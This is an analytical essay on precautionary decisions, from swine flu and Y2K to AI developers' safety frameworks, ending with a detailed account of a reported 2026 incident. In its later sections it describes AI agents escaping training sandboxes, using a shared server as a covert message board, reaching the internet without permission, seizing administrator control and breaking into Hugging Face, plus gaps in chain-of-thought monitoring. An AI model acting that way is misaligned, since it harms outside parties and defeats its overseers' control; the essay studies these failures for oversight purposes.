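Sencer's staff argued against waiting because a shot takes two weeks to work and air travelers could spread flu around the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The program's record supports them. In the second week of November it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate it would have needed 33 weeks to reach everyone. Skeptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone in two months if swine flu had reappeared. People would certainly have been keener to get the shot, but two months is still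 a very optimistic estimate.

A plan to wait would have been a real risk in March 1976, but a much smaller one by October. Eight months had passed without another outbreak, including the southern hemisphere's flu season. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four of them had developed only minor symptoms. Sencer and Millar, who both helped run the program, still hold in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, but even they call the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

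### How common are false alarms?

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reviewed 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and found that only four met both of its criteria. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, not merely studied it, and later evidence had to show, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk.

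| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and American regulators' long reluctance to allow irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

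In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the review had classed many unproven risks as real. For example, it had counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was a real danger.

The criteria also make a false alarm very hard to confirm, because someone has to show that a thing is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the international cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. If regulators acted in all 32 unsettled cases, the share of false alarms among the 64 cases that were real, unsettled or false could be anything from 6%, if every unsettled risk is real, to 56%, if none is.

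Another gap is that the MMR case didn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Many British parents still refused it for their children because of a danger that did not exist, so the scare was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense.

The review is good evidence that critics' lists of overreactions are unreliable. It can't show how often regulators overreact, because it drew its cases from those lists rather than from a sample of everything regulators have done.

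### Why case histories mislead

Collections of missed alarms have the same problem. The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contained only missed alarms. According to Hansen and Tickner, its editors had invited industry to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones.

Sandman's point about near misses at exploded tanks also applies to ignored warnings, because people study the cases that ended in disaster. Suppose 1,000 factories ignore a warning about the same valve, and ten later explode. An investigator who visits only those ten will find an ignored warning every time, even though 99% of the factories that ignored it did not explode.

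The swine flu advisers made a similar mistake. One argument for the program was that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. But good records covered only the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and hardly anyone would have noticed a new strain that died out in one barracks. Doctors noticed the Fort Dix strain because New Jersey's chief epidemiologist had bet an army doctor that the base had a flu epidemic, and the army doctor sent samples to a laboratory to settle the bet.

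A fair test of whether acting early was a mistake has to include a record of every warning of a given kind, even those that came to nothing, along with what the organization did and what happened next. The comparison of two rules for repairing software came close, because it included the flaws that nobody attacked. Most of the famous cases in engineering and medicine have no such record.

### Knowing how it ended

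Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn what had happened. The other four groups each read that a different outcome had happened, so most of these readers were misinformed.

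People who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Across all the accounts, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by about 11 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect remained.

This is *hindsight bias*. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three replications of the 1975 paper. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. Many later experiments with other tasks have also found the bias, so it is probably real, but the 1975 figures are a poor estimate of its size.

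Hindsight bias makes missed alarms look more careless than they were and false alarms look sillier. It may have affected the best evidence against the swine flu program. Neustadt and Fineberg collected the advisers' odds of 2% to 20% in interviews after the pandemic did not appear, and some advisers may have remembered being more doubtful than they were. We could check this if the odds had been written down on 10 March, but Sencer was proud of having refused to give a number.

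### What false alarms do to the next warning

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues measured the effect of false alarms on nurses in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a child's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. The researchers filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action.

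The researchers then timed the nurses' responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The more needless alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one, a pattern known as *alarm fatigue*. The study was observational, so other things may explain part of the delay, such as the nurse being busy or having just checked on that child.

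When 99 alarms in 100 mean nothing, a nurse with other patients to look after may reasonably respond more slowly. But the hundredth alarm sounds the same, so the nurse may be slow to respond to that one too. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for sounding an alarm.

### When a precaution works

Some apparent false alarms are successful precautions. People often call this the *prevention paradox*, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term to describe how a measure that greatly helps a population may do little for each person in it.

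The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example, though people still argue about it. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent, by most estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they found and fixed serious faults, and that late starters benefited from software that others had paid to correct. Some of the faults they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

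Quiggin's comparison is the right kind of evidence because it includes those who ignored the warning. Shared software weakens the comparison, but probably not enough to justify all the spending. Repairing an air traffic control system in advance made sense. Much stronger evidence was needed to justify early repairs to office programs that staff could fix the morning after they failed, and for many of those programs, waiting would have been cheaper.

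### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in fairly convincing prose. The company published only a small version. It withheld the full one because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November.

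In the meantime, outside researchers studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers often thought its writing credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. Both findings demonstrated what the model could be used for, but OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. By then, withholding the model could no longer prevent much, because two Brown University graduates had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

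Skeptics now bring up GPT-2 when an AI company says a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had treated the model with outsized caution relative to its apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected that this rewrote history. He agreed that releasing everything at once would probably have been fine, but said this didn't make it the responsible choice given what people knew in 2019.

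Brundage has the better argument about the decision itself. The delay lasted less than nine months, and OpenAI could have ended it at any time. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common a few years later, with better models, so the fear was reasonable but premature. The critics have a stronger point about the announcement. Many people remember only that headlines called a model too dangerous to release and that little happened afterward, which makes it easier for them to dismiss warnings about far more capable models.

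## What do AI developers' own rules count as enough evidence?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it had no written rule about which abilities made a model too dangerous to release. The leading developers now have such rules, known as *frontier safety frameworks*. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to have one.

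### How a framework works

A framework names a capability threshold, describes how the company will test for it, lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, and specifies who decides.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches High for biology if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. A staff group recommends what to do, company leaders accept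 or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Its tests have a lower alert threshold, which is meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. Before a general release, the company's governance bodies must decide that the *safety case*, a written argument backed by evidence, is adequate.

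The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July calls for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Its thresholds cover AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, AI in a position to commit sabotage, and AI that automates research. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment is adequate.

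No framework gives a number for how improbable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "sufficiently" small or an argument "strong". The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, counts an event as a precursor once the chance of core damage reaches one in a million. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards don't address the level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". A number would be hard to defend because nobody can estimate these risks well. But without one, people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about whether the company has met its own standard.

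### Which side has to produce the evidence?

A company can require safeguards once someone shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can require them unless someone shows that the model hasn't. The choice matters because the available tests are better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to satisfy new laws, says its own tests are better at ruling out a capability than at confirming one. A model that fails textbook questions about growing viruses probably can't guide a novice through the work, provided that the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities and it wasn't hiding them. But a model that answers every question may still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. As models improve, they start to pass the easy tests, and for months or years nobody knows whether they have crossed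 the threshold. The second rule, unlike the first, requires extra safeguards during that time.

Anthropic has used the second rule since October 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

The action-threshold formula supports these rules, at least for safeguards of moderate cost. Suppose filters and extra security cost $100 million a year and would prevent half of a $200 billion catastrophe. They are worth having if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold, and a model past it has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe each year, the overall probability is 0.2% a year. The company should add the safeguards even though the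 model is probably not dangerous. These figures are invented, but the result holds for a wide range of values because the loss is so large.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. The safeguards included filters that block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output.

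The most striking result in Claude Opus 4's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score. The margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

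Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older, lighter safeguards.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biology. OpenAI had tested it with written questions about biological threats and exercises in fixing failed laboratory procedures. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. This was less direct evidence of potential harm than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's tests measured the model's knowledge, while Anthropic's trial measured how much better people did with the model.

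In both cases the company acted on weaker evidence than CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, long required before it ordered a repair. This was easier than it sounds, since both companies released their products on the day they announced the safeguards. The decisions are good evidence that developers will add filters when they are in doubt, but much weaker evidence about what a developer will do when the rule requires it to stop.

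### Did OpenAI's models reach "Critical"?

That question came up in July 2026, after two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Several experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed that. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the Critical threshold, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

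A model can meet the definition in either of two ways:

1. It finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
2. Told only what to achieve, it devises "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carries them out from start to finish.

The first is hard to establish from one incident. The models had exploited previously unknown flaws, but a single break-in can't cover "many" systems. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that thought the models had crossed the line, also conceded to Nolan that it was unclear whether the flaws were severe enough. The critics had a better case under the second, which has no requirement for severity or number of systems. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the strategy was not novel, since the framework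 doesn't define "hardened" or "novel".

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a new model that was not involved in the break-in.

If OpenAI had asked the same question about the models that broke into Hugging Face, it is hard to see how it could have ruled out Critical. The definition can be read as unmet if the models must be proven to meet it, but someone who asks whether Critical can be ruled out will probably read it as met. Much of the dispute was therefore about the burden of proof, which the definition doesn't specify.

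OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, both using previously unknown flaws. The attacks are impressive, but they don't obviously cover "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's definition requires. OpenAI seems to have read its definition sensibly instead of literally, which makes a literal defense of the July classification less convincing.

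The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It had also paused some training after the break-in. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same post, then released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). This may well be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether it has met it, so it can decide when the halt ends.

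Some of the evidence for the safeguards was encouraging. In tests designed to draw models into attacking surrounding systems instead of solving a task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, a model that refused 91.5% of them would comply at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI has other layers of defense, including filters and account monitoring, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, but it does show how much depends on what counts as "sufficiently".

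In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, critics told Fortune that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High for cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misaligned behavior. Nolan reports that OpenAI thought the safeguards applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. That phrase appears in the risk column of a table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column requires the safeguards for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. The framework can be read either way, and OpenAI decides which reading to apply.

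### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original version, the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the "strong argument" standard is one of its recommendations for the industry.

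Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. A pause by one company may therefore prevent little of the loss, which raises the formula's threshold for pausing.

That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what rivals would do. Anthropic relaxed a precaution because it feared a situation that, by its own acknowledgment, had not yet arisen.

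The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Another is when it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and its own safeguards are not as good. Both commitments depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic often won't have. If that evidence is unclear, the policy doesn't require a delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

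Anthropic's most visible precautions since then have been discretionary. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, mostly so that they could repair important software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check individual flaws once the software's makers had repaired them, which made this better evidence than a score on a private test. This was one of Anthropic's most cautious release decisions, yet its framework has no capability threshold for hacking.

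Anthropic responded to an incident that summer by pausing some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that reassigned teams had to meet set criteria before going back. Those criteria are worth copying, because a pause without them tends to end when people get impatient.

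On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the next delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

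Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about the size of the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model behind the figure gave a slightly low estimate. Starting a training run six weeks late can set progress back by less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. He expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. He predicted that if the company kept this up while AI was speeding up AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks.

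Lifland's estimate is about when dangerous abilities will arrive, while Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment. If they achieve that, they will have been useful even if progress barely slows, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and the announcement doesn't rule that out.

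In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would therefore have to become convinced of the danger before stopping altogether, whereas doubt about safety is enough for it to use filters. A higher standard is appropriate for a much more drastic action, but Amodei doesn't say what observation would change his mind.

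### Why fix thresholds in advance?

A company that writes down its threshold early does so before it knows which product the rule will delay. On the night before a launch, NASA and Thiokol argued about what a 40°F limit referred to, when one answer meant postponing the launch. The swine flu program had no trigger for moving from storing vaccine to injecting it, so it went ahead with injections after the evidence for a pandemic had faded. A written threshold also gives staff time to prepare. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them partly because it had expected for more than a year that it would need them.

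Outsiders also benefit. The dispute over "Critical" was unsatisfying, but critics could at least quote OpenAI's own words and ask what they meant. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

A threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures, and OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it had to build a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Anthropic says it can't specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

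Tests can also reveal danger too late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how dangerous the newest AI systems are over time and how dangerous testers think they are. Testing can fail because the estimates are too low or because of a delay in noticing that a system has crossed a threshold. Competition between developers and uncertainty about how fast abilities will grow make both failures more likely.

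The two failures can combine. Suppose the dangerous level of ability is 80, ability rises by 2 points a month, tests underestimate it by 10 points, and the company tests every six months. If the company waits for a score of 80, it will notice the danger five to eleven months late. To be sure of a warning in time, it has to act at a score of 58, because the tests miss 10 points and ability can rise by another 12 before the next round. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, it has to act at 46. Google DeepMind tries to leave this kind of margin with its alert thresholds.

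Anthropic originally had a fixed margin too. It removed that margin in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests. In the example, the longer interval uses up 6 points of warning, so the change is worthwhile only if better tests recover at least that much. If anything, the uncertainty Anthropic cited is a reason for a larger margin.

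Lifland doubts that capability thresholds are the right tool for slowing development. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since computing power is easier to measure than danger. A cap would avoid arguments about what a test result means, but it would also slow harmless research.

The most serious weakness is that a company can change its own rule. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. One revision, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic applied that standard for the first time. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't much affect the risks in question. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard to know whether this argument or the approaching deadline prompted the change. The company also reworked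 its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, less than two weeks after it first said that a model might be Critical for cybersecurity, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Revisions can also strengthen the rules. Anthropic's April 2026 change let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews, and OpenAI said its new framework would cover more of the training process. A ban on changes would also leave companies following rules written for models that no longer exist. Anthropic requires its board to approve each change and publishes a log, so outsiders can at least see what changed and when. It could go further by making any loosening apply only to models whose training has not yet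 begun. The company could then still correct a bad rule, but would lose most of the temptation to loosen one because a current model is about to violate it.

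## What did an AI developer do when its own agents gave early warnings?

A capability threshold is of limited help when agents start doing things nobody asked for during routine training and testing. OpenAI staff first saw this more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they had two more warnings before the break-in.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, the company published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Platformer pointed out that no law required this much detail.

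### Late May: one team notices

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install programs from a shared software server.

Some of the training tasks were impossible by accident. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and left their own, until the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to.

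OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, how it interpreted the behavior or whom it told. The team may have thought it was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Reward hacking is an old problem, and most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. Stopping would have interrupted training runs for research models that OpenAI never planned to release. That is more disruptive than stopping a test, but the team could have warned the security team with just a message.

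In a more serious incident on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them without permission to create a repository on Hugging Face. The agents apparently did no damage, and OpenAI's account doesn't indicate that anyone noticed at the time. OpenAI has found no connection between this incident and the July break-in at the same company.

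### 27 June: the run goes on

The July break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. On 26 June agents taking this test gained administrator control of the shared server. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff that something was scanning the internal network.

The alert was genuine, and the staff correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They then advised that the run did not need to stop. If they made a mistake, it was in judging how much the alert mattered.

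OpenAI hasn't explained the advice. One plausible reason is that people expect hacking in a hacking test, so behavior that would be alarming in an accounting program looks normal there. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on a judgment made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as the agent acquires new abilities. He thought each such change should prompt a new decision on whether to continue. By 27 June there had been a large change, because the agents were attacking the environment around the test as well as the programs in it.

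OpenAI doesn't say how much a stop would have cost, but it suspended its hacking tests for about two days in early July, so a similar delay is a fair guess. Suppose a two-day pause cost $2 million in idle computers and staff time, a break-in at another company would cost $50 million, and pausing to investigate would prevent half of that loss. Pausing would then be worth the money if the chance of a break-in were above 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why the advice was not absurd. Someone who knew only what the on-call staff had found could have put the chance of an outside break-in below 8%. That would have been much harder for someone who also knew what the other team had seen in May.

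### 5 to 7 July: a security fault

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders investigated an alert and found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server as an administrator. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

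This was a quick and thorough response to a security flaw, but the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board, which the on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. They had an explanation for how the agents got in, and they fixed the flaw, but nothing they did changed the agents' reasons for looking for a way in.

The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the open internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, according to OpenAI's log, and had a new message board later that day. The repair prevented very little because persistent agents could look for another flaw.

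The tests had already stopped, so keeping them stopped would only have lengthened the delay. OpenAI could have used the time to ask why agents in a test had taken over a server outside it.

### 11 to 21 July: finding out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

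On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), those agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI then stopped ExploitGym altogether and made its role public on 21 July.

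The agents' activity inside OpenAI played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

### Why the signals did not add up

By 5 July three groups at OpenAI each had part of the evidence. One had seen agents reach the internet, another had seen them cooperate and scan the network, and a third had seen that they could take over a server. Suppose each group initially put the chance that the agents would attack another company at 1%, and each signal was five times as likely if the agents were going to attack as if they weren't. A group with one signal would then put the chance at about 5%, below the 8% threshold. Anyone with two signals would put it at 20%, and anyone with all three at 56%. This overstates the effect, because the signals had a common cause and so weren't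 independent. Even so, three groups can each reasonably decide to carry on when the company as a whole has enough evidence to stop.

How the behavior was categorized also mattered. OpenAI now says that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Security responders try to find out how an intruder got in and whether that route is now closed. They usually can't learn a human attacker's motives, but these agents had written theirs down in a *chain of thought*, the text in which such models reason before they act. Some agents wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. OpenAI had automated monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests.

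It is also unclear who could have stopped the run. The on-call staff "advised", but OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. After the incident, it planned to settle who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that people had not been sure. It was also still building a tool that could halt every test of a given type across the company.

General warnings already existed. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a report on 44 incidents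 in which agents from several developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These warnings did not show that a particular test would go wrong, but they made it harder to dismiss sandbox escapes as a curiosity.

### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post the same day it wrote that they "should have". Axios and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both quoted the milder "could have" wording.

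"Should have" concedes that at least one decision was unreasonable at the time, while "could have" does not. Neither document specifies which signals it means, so OpenAI has admitted a mistake without saying who made it or when.

Hindsight bias probably makes the June alert look clearer now than it did then. A fairer test is what a sensible person would have decided with the facts that someone in the company already had. By that test, the advice of 27 June is debatable, but the restart on 7 July is hard to defend, because by then OpenAI had proof that agents had taken over a server, and its own staff had seen them reach the internet and coordinate. It seems right to say that the company should have acted differently, though it may be unfair to say the same of the people who were on call.

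### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a paging system. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule reverses that burden of proof, so a run stops unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue. Thirty minutes is short enough to matter, since on 11 July more than eleven hours passed between when the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server and when they first ran a command on one.

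The rule makes sense if pauses are cheap and enough severe alerts are real. Suppose a pause of a few hours costs $100,000 and, when the alert is real, prevents half of a $50 million loss. Pausing is then worthwhile if at least one severe alert in 250 is real. If pausing a large training run costs $2 million, at least two in 25 must be real. OpenAI's account of the rule doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its monitors are that accurate.

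Frequent false alarms could also cause alarm fatigue, as they seem to have among the nurses in Bonafide's study. Researchers whose work keeps stopping may become quick to declare alerts false or press for a narrower definition of "most severe".

The phrase "false positive" is also ambiguous. The June alert was a true positive, but staff judged the behavior tolerable. The rule would have required a pause if "false positive" means only that the monitor was wrong about what the agents were doing. If the phrase also covers real behavior that someone considers harmless, the same staff could have let the run continue. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by requiring a pause after any confirmed boundary crossing, even one the responders consider harmless.

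The rule covers stopping tests, but the worse decision in July was to restart them. OpenAI paused its tests that month, and the agents were back on the internet within hours of the tests resuming. A pause reduces risk while it lasts, but afterward the risk depends on what the company has learned and changed. OpenAI says it will also have clearer rules about who can approve a restart, but it has not published what evidence that person will need.

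OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so they should do well on it. The company had also received a genuine alert two weeks before the break-in, so an earlier page would have helped only if people had acted on it. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

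### Triggers and the training pause
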